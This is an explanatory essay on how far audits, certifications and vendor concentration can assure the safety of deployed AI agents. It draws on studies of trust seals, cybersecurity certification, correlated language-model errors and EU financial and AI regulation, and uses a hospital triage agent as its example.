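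Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so it would survive losing Anthropic as a client. But part of its business depends on Anthropic's products, and a damaging report could embarrass Accenture in front of the clients it advises to use them. Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem when it announced the deal, saying that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet. A pooled fund would be close to the system in Gujarat if the companies also stopped choosing their evaluators.

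### Proposed rules and the Illinois audits

Brundage and colleagues propose rules that would deal with many of these conflicts. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between an audit firm and an AI company. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the co-authors work at AIUC, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the problems well, and their employers would also gain from a larger market for audits.

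OpenAI's protocols for assessors include versions of two of these rules, covering conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Standard terms are further from being adopted. Each evaluator still negotiates its own deal, and the table above shows how much these deals can differ.

The proposal also includes four levels of assurance, which would show readers how far an auditor relied on the company's word. At the lowest level, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't feasible yet, but a label stating the level would still help a buyer who currently sees only the word "independent".

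Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created after Enron's collapse to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB, so an audit firm can't cut its inspector's budget by taking its business elsewhere. Like the Gujarat reform, the PCAOB provides a check on auditors, but it mostly leaves out the reform's changes to how auditors are paid. Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

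Illinois will be the first American state to require audits of large developers of the most capable AI models. These companies will need an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). They will no longer be able to avoid scrutiny by declining to hire an auditor, and regular demand for audits should attract more people who can do them.

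But compulsory audits can still be dishonest. The plants in Gujarat were already legally required to hire auditors when those auditors missed most of the violators. The reports changed because the plants lost control over choosing and paying their auditors, and because somebody went back to repeat the measurements. The Illinois audits will be more useful if the state or another independent body repeats some of the work. They will also cover the company that built the model, not the sixty-employee vendor that turned it into an agent for the hospital group.

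## Whether certified vendors are safer than uncertified ones

Weak checks on assurance providers matter to the hospital group because they let unsound vendors get certificates. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much this weakens a certificate as evidence that a vendor is sound.

Suppose that 70 per cent of vendors are sound and that 95 per cent of the sound ones obtain a certificate. Call the share of unsound vendors that also obtain it *q*. Sound vendors with certificates then make up 0.7 × 0.95 of all vendors, and unsound vendors with certificates make up 0.3 × *q*, so the chance that a certified vendor is sound is

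0.665 / (0.665 + 0.3*q*)

| Unsound vendors that get the certificate (*q*) | Chance that a certified vendor is sound | Chance that an uncertified vendor is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the result depends much more on *q*, the pass rate of unsound vendors, than on the pass rate of sound ones. If *q* is 60 per cent, certifying every sound vendor instead of 95 per cent of them raises the 0.79 by less than 0.01. Cutting *q* to 10 per cent raises it by 0.17.

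The same document can belong in different rows for different questions. If "sound" means that the vendor promptly cancels former employees' passwords, *q* may be low, because a SOC 2 accountant tests for that. If it means that the agent alerts a nurse to chest pain, the accountant probably never checked. Vendors whose agents fail at this will get SOC 2 reports about as often as other vendors, so the report should not change the compliance officer's view of whether the agent is sound in this sense.

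### Who applies for a certificate

The value of *q* depends on who applies as well as who passes. Suppose every unsound vendor applies and the examiner rejects half of them, while only half the sound vendors apply and all of those pass. Half of each group is then certified, so the certificate is useless as evidence, even though the examiner rejected many unsound vendors. If even fewer sound vendors applied, a certified vendor would be more likely to be unsound than an uncertified one. This is adverse selection, in which the vendors with the most to hide are the most eager to be certified.

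Good vendors can also use a certificate to stand out if earning it takes them less work than it takes bad vendors. A vendor that already reviews its staff accounts and tests its backups might need 100 hours to prepare for an audit, while a vendor starting from nothing might need 2,000. If the certificate brings in enough business to justify 500 hours of work, only the good vendor will apply. But the certificate won't distinguish them if a careless vendor can pass the audit in an afternoon with ready-made evidence.

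Investors seem to regard certificates as good news. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification and found that share prices reacted positively on average. This doesn't show that certified companies are more secure, because a certificate can help a company win contracts without making it any harder to break into.

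If a study finds that certified companies do better, the reason could be that careful companies get certified or that certification makes companies more careful. A deployer choosing between two vendors can benefit from picking the certified one in either case. The difference becomes important when large customers start to require the certificate, because careless vendors then get it too. This shrinks any advantage that came from careful companies choosing to get certified, but not one that came from certification itself.

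### Websites with trust seals

The clearest measured case of adverse selection involves TRUSTe, a company that sold websites a privacy seal to display. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal using ratings from SiteAdvisor, where Edelman served on the advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail sent to it. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

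Edelman looked at about half a million popular sites. Of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the sites without one. Untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal, so a visitor who saw it should have trusted the site slightly less. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways.

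A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites (about 1 per cent) were untrustworthy. With so few bad sites, its better record could be due to chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and later closed its privacy seal to new applicants, apparently because too few sites had joined.

TRUSTe's membership got worse as it grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but by January 2006, 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members were. (The 5.4 per cent figure covers only popular sites.) Edelman had no old test results, so he judged past members by their later behaviour. He argues that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and worse sites then profited from it because users were slow to notice the change. The membership of a new AI certification scheme could also get worse, so a good record among its first holders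 would be weak evidence that later ones are safe.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected these findings when an early version came out. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. If so, TRUSTe did have an effect. Edelman's numbers don't contradict that, because he measured which sites ended up with the seal, not how certification changed them. The two sides also judged sites by different standards. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send. A tester who gave an address to Maxmoolah, a certified site, received 485 emails a week as a result, which someone who reads "trust" on a seal would hardly expect.

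*Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) studied seals that were supposed to show that a website was secure. Companies such as McAfee issued them after automated scans. The researchers paired 2,238 sites that had seals with 2,238 that didn't, matching them by type of business and popularity, and checked each for nine visible signs of good or bad security practice.

The sites with seals were clearly better on one sign and clearly worse on two. More of them protected cookies (small files that can keep a visitor logged in) from being read by malicious scripts, at 42 per cent against 30 per cent of the others. But fewer, for example, had tokens that stop another website from submitting a form in a visitor's name, at 6 per cent against 12 per cent. The remaining signs showed no clear difference. The researchers counted precautions, not break-ins, but the results give a shopper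 little reason to prefer a site with a seal.

The researchers also asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them. Nine agreed, and the researchers found serious flaws in seven, spending no more than a working day on each site. Before any test began, the apostrophe in "don't" in their request caused a database error at one certified shop, which revealed a flaw. They didn't attack any sites without seals, so their results don't show that sites with seals were worse, but they do suggest that flawed sites could get seals easily. When the researchers built a shop with planted flaws, the best of eight seal providers found 5 of the 11 it checked for, and two found none. Rahaman and colleagues later found much the same with card-payment scanners.

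### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

For whole companies, some of the most encouraging figures come from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that covers five areas of basic security. At the ordinary level, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies its answers. The higher level, Plus, adds independent testing. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's technology department, DSIT, cites insurance data for 2022 in which certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. A minister put the figure at 92 per cent in a speech the UK government published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*.

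Insurance claims are better evidence than opinions, because an insurer has to pay them. But fewer than 1 per cent of eligible organisations were certified, as The Record pointed out, and they may already have been unusually careful. Certified organisations thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the same controls without certification.

Certified organisations could make 80 per cent fewer claims than uncertified ones even if certification had no effect, because careful organisations may be more likely to get certified. Suppose careful organisations have a 1 per cent chance of making a claim each year and careless ones have a 6 per cent chance. If all the certified organisations are careful, but only a fifth of the uncertified ones are, the uncertified group's average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6, or 5 per cent. The certified group's average is 1 per cent, which is 80 per cent lower.

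DSIT's evaluation also surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held the certificate and 516 that never had. It didn't match the two groups in detail, so differences between them could also reflect which kinds of organisation choose to get certified. However, 35 per cent of the certified group said they first applied mainly because government contracts required it. Comparing their claims before and after certification would be especially useful, since many of them presumably had no particular enthusiasm for security.

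### Breaches at companies with ISO 27001 or SOC 2

The evidence on ISO 27001 is weaker, and much of it comes from companies that sell certification. BSI's *How an information security management system can help your business* reports that security incidents decreased at 51.6 per cent of certified organisations. A reader can't tell whether that is good without the figure for uncertified organisations over the same period.

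The finding in PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015* could be due to chance, because certified companies were fairly rare. If 5 per cent of large companies had the certificate and it made no difference, a list of 20 large breaches would still have a 36 per cent chance of including no certified companies (0.95^20). A student thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches and identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas most relevant to prevention. But a study that starts from breached companies can't give a breach rate, which also requires counting the companies that weren't breached.

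ISO 27001 certifies how an organisation manages security, but it evidently doesn't guarantee that basic controls are in place. In DSIT's evaluation, 42 per cent of the 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the basic Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but organisations have little reason to understate their security in a government survey.

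No published study seems to compare breaches at companies with and without SOC 2 reports. The closest work, Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, examines which companies get SOC audits, a category that includes SOC 2 and related reports. It found that about 29 per cent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had them. Companies that manage data for corporate customers were more likely to have them. SOC audits were associated with about $900,000 a year in extra audit-related fees.

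Selection effects could make SOC 2 reports look less useful than they are. A company that stores other companies' data is an attractive target, so it may suffer more breaches than a cement maker with no SOC 2 report, even if its security is much better. A fair comparison would need companies that hold similar data and face similar attackers.

### HITRUST's breach figures

HITRUST runs a security certification scheme widely used in American healthcare. Its *Trust Report 2026* (2026) states that 99.62 per cent of certified environments reported no breach in 2025, and contrasts this with surveys in which at least 40 per cent of organisations had suffered a breach.

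The comparison is unfair, partly because an "environment" may be one system within a company, while the surveys cover the whole company. If each system had a 0.38 per cent chance of a breach in a year, a company with 50 independent systems would have a 17 per cent chance of at least one. The surveys also use broader definitions, and the British one, for example, counts attacks as well as breaches.

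*Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2023) provides a more cautious baseline. Using a public database of known breaches, it found that American listed companies had at least one breach in about 1.2 per cent of company-years (one company observed for one year). HITRUST's rate of 0.38 per cent is still lower, but by a factor of roughly three instead of a hundred. Even this comparison is rough, since Liu's data are older and cover whole companies.

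HITRUST also depends heavily on certified companies to report their own breaches. Their contracts require them to, and for one type of certificate an assessor asks about breaches after a year. HITRUST also searches public sources, and found that none of the 50 largest of the 710 health breaches listed on a US government website in 2025 were in a certified environment.

HITRUST has an obvious interest in reporting a low breach figure, but most certification schemes don't collect one at all. HITRUST could also use its assessment scores for a much better study, comparing organisations that just reached the minimum score for certification with those that just missed it. The two groups should be similar apart from the certificate. HITRUST would have to find out about breaches at the companies that failed, which have less reason to report them.

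### Evidence that examinations improve security

Preparing for an audit may make a company fix problems, even if the certificate is of little use to a buyer. In DSIT's evaluation, some organisations said in interviews that certification had made them aware of gaps, which they then closed. HITRUST reports that returning customers had 11 to 50 per cent fewer required fixes on average than all customers, depending on the type of assessment. Some of that difference may be due to selection, if companies with many problems tend not to return.

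Better evidence comes from Liu's work on ordinary financial audits, in which auditors test some of the computer controls behind a company's accounts. Liu used two events that improved a company's auditor without the company choosing a better one: the PCAOB's first inspection of the audit firm, and a breach at another of the firm's clients, from which the auditors could learn lessons for their other clients.

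Liu compared the same pairs of client and auditor before and after two events: the auditor's first inspection and a breach at another of its clients. The control group was clients whose auditors had not yet gone through the event. After the first inspection, the likelihood of a breach fell by about 20 per cent, although this was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a fairly weak standard. After a breach at another client, it fell by about 40 per cent among the auditor's clients in other states. Leaving out clients in the same state made it less likely that they had heard about the breach locally. The published version, *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2025), also concludes that clients of auditors who improve their testing of computer controls are significantly less likely to have breaches.

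This is evidence of an effect rather than selection, so it partly supports the defenders. But all of these companies were already audited, so the gain came from better auditing, not from having an audit at all. Similarly, plants in Gujarat cut pollution after their auditors became more honest. The inspection result comes mainly from small audit firms. Financial auditors also have different duties from the accountants who write SOC 2 reports, though both test who can get into a system.

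The controls themselves also seem to work. This is hard to study because companies often buy more security after an attack, which can make security look like a cause of attacks. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* surveyed Israeli firms and used their answers about a cybersecurity directive to isolate differences in precautions that didn't result from earlier attacks. It found that firms with more controls were less likely to suffer an incident. If a certificate gets a vendor to adopt controls it would otherwise have skipped, the vendor's customers are probably safer, even if they never read the certificate.

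### No outcome studies for ISO 42001 or AIUC-1

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether vendors with ISO 42001 or AIUC-1 certificates have fewer incidents than vendors without them. Both schemes are young, and serious incidents are rare enough that a study would need many vendors. If 2 per cent of uncertified vendors had a serious incident each year and certification halved that rate, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 vendors in each group for a year, and learn about their incidents, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

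Testing the products would give an answer sooner. Researchers could send the same 300 patient messages to certified and uncertified agents built for the same job and count the symptoms each agent missed, much as SiteAdvisor tested websites whether or not they had a seal. To learn whether certification makes agents safer or safer vendors are more likely to become certified, researchers could test each agent before its vendor applied and again after certification, and compare the changes with those in agents whose vendors were still waiting.

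## Dependence on a few vendors and a few auditors

When many deployers rely on the same vendor, it matters whether incidents happen separately or all at once. No vendor's certificate shows this, and researchers would still need to find it out even if they knew that certified vendors had half as many incidents as uncertified ones.

Suppose a hundred deployers each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious AI failure every year. In one case, each uses a different vendor and the failures are independent. In the other, all hundred use the same vendor and fail only when it does.

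| | A hundred independent vendors | One shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a year | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten years with no failures | About 1 in 23,000 | 90% |

The shared vendor looks much better most of the time. Ten years without an incident is the most likely outcome, but customers who see it may conclude that the vendor is unusually safe. An accountant would test the same controls and sign the same opinion whether the vendor had one customer or a hundred.

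A joint failure is also worse for each deployer. If the agent fails only at the hospital group, the vendor's engineers can spend the whole day on it, but if it fails at a hundred hospitals, they have to divide their time among them. A promise of compensation may also be worth little, because the vendor may be unable to pay everyone. A vendor with sixty employees that owed $500,000 to each of a hundred customers would owe $50 million.

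### How concentrated each layer is

Three companies dominate the cloud hosting market. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26 per cent of worldwide spending in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent. Their combined 61 per cent is slightly below the 63 per cent reported for the same quarter a year earlier in *Cloud Market Share Trends* (Synergy Research Group, 2025). But the market grew by 55 per cent over that year, so customers now spend far more with the three.

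The market for AI models is more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic gets 55 per cent of what businesses spend on connecting their software to models, OpenAI 31 per cent and Google 9 per cent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of large companies by another venture capital firm, put OpenAI's share of their spending on models at about 56 per cent. The two firms disagree about which company leads, but both found that one company receives more than half of the spending they measured.

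Payment records avoid some of the problems with surveys. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 44.8 per cent of the American businesses using Ramp, a payments company, paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI. Only 56.8 per cent paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 per cent, or half of those paying for AI, must have paid both companies, though many presumably use the two for different jobs.

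Vendors also share auditors and compliance software. AIUC runs the technical tests for every AIUC-1 certificate, so if its tests leave out messages that mention a symptom in passing, no agent is tested on them for certification. ISO 42001 has more certifiers, but experienced audit teams are probably still scarce.

For SOC 2, the hospital group can learn more about its dependence on particular auditors from its own files than from market-share figures. Suppose it has forty vendors with SOC 2 reports, and one accounting firm signed fifteen of them. If that firm turns out to have signed without checking, the group can no longer rely on any of the fifteen. Reports signed by different firms can also become unreliable together, since the firms may rely on evidence from the same compliance software. The Delve leak put nearly 500 reports in doubt at once.

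### Language models make the same mistakes

A deployer that uses models from different companies may still face joint failures, because models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a public leaderboard to compare 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

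Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for deployers, who will mostly be choosing between the accurate ones.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. Each employer picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With twenty employers, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent (0.75^20) if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of that gap is legitimate, because a poorly qualified applicant should do badly with every employer, but an applicant whom the models all underrate can also be turned down everywhere.

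Models can also agree on a wrong answer because the question makes it tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong option. It compared 38 models and measured the difference between each pair by how well a compression program could shrink their combined writing. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Choosing models that differ more could therefore reduce shared failures by about half, but wouldn't eliminate them.

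A vote among several models can be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

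The results are more encouraging for software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers wrote the same program separately and still made many of the same mistakes. This time, AI agents running models from several companies wrote 48 versions, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

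Voting still helped a good deal. On average, a single version failed on 387 cases and a majority vote of three failed on 131, about a third as many. If the versions had failed independently, the average for three would have been below one. A deployer who assumed independence would therefore expect the system to be hundreds of times safer than it is.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain they would have given if they had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share fell below 30 per cent.

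### Why two vendors may not be two safeguards

Two vendors often share a supplier. If vendors chose their model company in proportion to Menlo's spending shares, two vendors picked at random would have the same one about 41 per cent of the time (0.55² + 0.31² + 0.09²). For cloud hosts, the same calculation gives about 14 per cent. If vendors chose their model company and cloud host independently, two vendors would share at least one of them about 49 per cent of the time, before counting smaller components such as LiteLLM.

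Even two products with no supplier in common can fail on the same messages. Suppose the hospital group buys a second program, from another vendor, to reread each message and catch urgent ones that the agent missed. Each program misses 1 per cent of urgent messages that state a symptom plainly and 50 per cent of vague ones. A tenth of urgent messages are vague, so each program misses 5.9 per cent overall. Because both programs miss many of the vague messages, they will both miss the same message more often than the 0.35 per cent obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

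Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the formula for what this leaves out. The chance that both fail is the product of the two averages plus their covariance, which measures how far the two programs struggle with the same cases:

0.059 × 0.059 + 0.0216 ≈ 0.025

The two programs therefore miss 2.5 per cent of urgent messages in common, seven times the rate predicted by the multiplication. Out of 400 urgent messages a year, the agent alone would miss about 24, and the pair would miss 10 instead of one or two. The second program is probably still worth buying, but the hospital group would be wrong to treat it as a reason to cut the nurses' own checks.

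Ghanem points out that different vendors may train their models on much of the same public data, so a difference in vendor is a poor measure of independence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) supports this with a small experiment. A checker from another model family did not share fewer errors with the original judge, although the researchers had expected it to. The two models with the most similar errors came from different families. The experiment compared only a few models, so other pairs could well behave differently.

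Checks that work in a different way are more promising. Ghanem argues that fixed rules and formal proofs can restore independence for the faults they cover. The hospital group could, for example, alert a nurse to every message containing "chest" or "can't breathe", however the agent assesses it. This rule would raise false alarms for patients who mention living on Chestnut Street, and it would miss a man who writes that his left arm feels odd. But it would always flag the woman with the tight chest, even though her message was mostly about Tuesday's appointment.

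The same caution applies to the people who test agents. A tester may use one language model to grade another's replies, since reading thousands of them takes too long. Kim and colleagues found that the grading model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A certifier that grades agents this way needs people to check a sample of the grades.

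### What a small customer can ask of a large provider

Concentration also gives customers less leverage to get more than the standard documents. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Haranas. If the hospital group spent $1 million a year there, it would account for about one dollar in every 184,000 of the business's annual revenue at that rate. Losing that dollar would barely affect Amazon, so it can refuse an individual audit and offer the same SOC 2 report that other customers get. The financial start-up that Linford & Co described had this problem with its cloud provider.

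The model companies are in a similar position. Kharazian reports that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. Those few businesses may be able to negotiate extra tests or a warning before the model changes, but the vendor with sixty employees probably can't. Small customers have a better chance when they act together, for example through pooled audits.

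The hospital group has some power over its own vendor, which might lose a noticeable part of its income if the group left. The group can use this power to get answers about the agent, but it can't get evidence that the model company won't give the vendor.

### Whether a large provider is safer anyway

Large providers can afford better security, which is a good answer to much of this. A team that watches for intruders around the clock might cost $10 million a year. That is $10 per customer for a provider with a million customers, but far too much for a company with sixty employees. Spreading deployers across a hundred small vendors could leave them all relying on companies that have nobody on duty at night.

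The argument is sound but limited. Microsoft's lost signing key shows that a provider can afford good security and still not have it. The argument's strength also depends on whose risk is being considered. A deployer that cares only about its own chance of failure should prefer a shared vendor with a 0.5 per cent risk to a separate one with a 1 per cent risk.

Somebody responsible for a whole region's hospitals may see it differently, because the harm from joint failures can grow faster than their number. Suppose harm rises with the square of the number of hospitals that fail in the same year, so that ten failures are a hundred times as bad as one. If a hundred hospitals each used a separate, independent vendor with a 1 per cent yearly risk of failure, the expected harm would be about 2 units a year. If they all shared one vendor with the same risk, it would be 100, and halving that vendor's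 risk would reduce it to 50. The shared vendor's risk would have to be about one-fiftieth of a separate vendor's for the expected harm to be equal. If harm instead rose in proportion to the number of failures, any reduction in risk would make the shared vendor the better choice. The square is an invented rule, and the truth for hospitals probably lies somewhere between the two.

### How financial regulators respond

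Financial regulators have gone furthest in treating shared suppliers as a separate risk. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began to apply in January 2025, lets them oversee technology companies that many banks and insurers depend on. In November 2025 the three European Supervisory Authorities, which oversee banking, insurance and markets, published their first list of critical providers. The list has 19 companies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* also names IBM, Bloomberg and the telecoms company Orange.

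ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities started from registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. One bank's register shows only that bank's suppliers, but regulators who collect thousands of registers can see how many banks would fail together if a shared supplier failed. A vendor's certificate doesn't include this information.

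Designated providers can face direct audits, incident-reporting duties and possibly on-site inspections, according to Technology's Legal Edge. A regulator can therefore demand some things that a large provider might refuse to give an individual customer.

The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four as the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight began on 13 July 2026. The four must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November.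 Form3, which handles payments, runs its services on several clouds. That should help if one cloud goes down, but not if the fault is in Form3's own software.

An outage in the autumn before these designations showed why regulators were worried. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* recalls that a major failure of cloud infrastructure in October 2025 affected numerous financial firms and revealed how deeply the sector depends on a few providers. Each firm could have read its provider's reports and made a sensible choice without knowing how many others had chosen the same provider. One outage can't show how often this will happen, but it does show that joint failure isn't a purely theoretical risk.

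The UK regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system, and financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. Designation shows that many firms depend on a provider, but it isn't evidence that the provider is safe. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine companies on the UK list. Because the regime is for finance, these regulators won't examine whether the hospital group's agent notices a tight chest, though the group may benefit if its cloud host becomes more reliable.

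## What the law requires of deployers and what they can check themselves

If the hospital group were a bank in the European Union, it could use the vendor's certificates and audit reports, but for critical services it would eventually have to add its own checks.

### Limits on reliance in European finance

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, set out this principle in its *Guidelines on outsourcing* (Rummel, 2019), which state that for critical functions, banks "should not rely solely on these reports over time". In practice, a bank does its own audit or appoints its own external auditor.

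On 18 September 2026, the EBA published guidelines to replace those from 2019. The new guidelines leave out information technology services covered by DORA, as Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) explains. As of 1 October, the EBA hadn't set a date for them to take effect, and the 2019 guidelines stay in place until they do. DORA's rules, which already apply, are the ones that matter for a bank that buys an AI agent.

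The operative words are in a regulation that supplements DORA, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*. A financial firm "shall not over time rely solely on certifications" or on audit reports that the vendor makes available. Before it uses either, the firm must:

- be satisfied with the vendor's audit plan and the auditor's ability
- make sure that the scope covers the systems and key controls the firm itself has identified, now and in future versions
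- assess the contents on an ongoing basis and check that they aren't obsolete
- be satisfied that the auditor followed recognised standards and tested whether the key controls work in practice
- have a contractual right to ask for a wider scope
- have a contractual right to audit the vendor, alone or with other customers

A SOC 2 report would have to be Type 2 to meet these conditions. Even with one, the hospital group's folder would probably fail, because the group has no contract yet and no say in the vendor's audit plan. The condition about scope may be the most useful, because the bank decides which controls are key before looking for them in the report. A customer who starts with the report sees only the controls the vendor chose.

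"Over time" has no defined length. A bank could probably defend relying on a certificate for the first year if it had booked an audit for the next, but it would struggle to defend relying on one for ten years. Banks often pass the conditions on to the vendor in the contract, according to Pinsent Masons, but meeting them is mainly the bank's job, and the bank stays responsible for the service.

These rules are also a compromise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would not have accepted unlimited audits by every customer, according to an interview in Computer Weekly, so the EBA allowed certificates and joint audits as alternatives. A small bank may therefore never use its right to audit its cloud host.

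### American banks and hospitals

American banking regulators are less strict. In joint guidance from June 2023, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC told banks that hiring an outside company doesn't reduce their responsibility. They suggest that banks review SOC reports and certificates and consider whether the scope and results are relevant to the service. The guidance isn't binding law, and it has no equivalent of the European limit on relying solely on certificates. But the OCC fined Capital One over the bank's own cloud security, even though Amazon, its cloud provider, had SOC 2 reports.

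American hospitals have had even more freedom. The federal privacy law HIPAA requires them to have a contract with any vendor that handles their patient data, in which the vendor promises to protect it. The health department has long told hospitals that the privacy rules don't require them to monitor how the vendor does this. In January 2025 it proposed that hospitals obtain written verification of each vendor's technical safeguards every year, but this too would come from the vendor.

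### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives deployers duties of their own, but most of these concern high-risk systems and don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay partly to the European standards bodies missing two deadlines. Those bodies published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

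Deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the instructions for use, provide competent human oversight, monitor the system and keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must also tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents. Public bodies and private bodies that provide public services will have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using most Annex III systems. Deployers can't meet any of these duties by relying on a vendor's certificate. However, Article 26 doesn't require them to test an agent before buying it.

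It is unclear whether a European hospital's version of the agent would be high-risk. Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". An agent that decides which messages a nurse sees immediately does something close to triage, but the vendor may describe it as a scheduling assistant. If the vendor sells it only for scheduling and the hospital uses it for triage, the hospital could take on the much heavier duties of a provider, because under the Act a deployer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one counts as its provider.

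The agent might also count as a medical device. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the Medical Devices Regulation among the product laws that can make an AI system high-risk if an outside body has to assess the product before sale.

Small differences in use can also change whether a system is high-risk. In guidance on another part of Annex III, the European Commission treats a system as high-risk if it decides who is eligible for preventive screening. It doesn't apply that label to a system that only identifies people who need preventive care, as long as nobody uses the output to influence access to the service.

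Many agents will also be exempt for a while because they predate the rules. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system on the EU market before December 2027 is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Vendors and regulators may well disagree about whether giving an old agent a new language model counts as a substantial modification.

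### Who bears the loss when a report is wrong

Suppose the hospital group relies on a false SOC 2 report, the agent leaks patients' messages, and the clean-up costs $2 million. The group could try to recover that cost from the vendor or the accountant.

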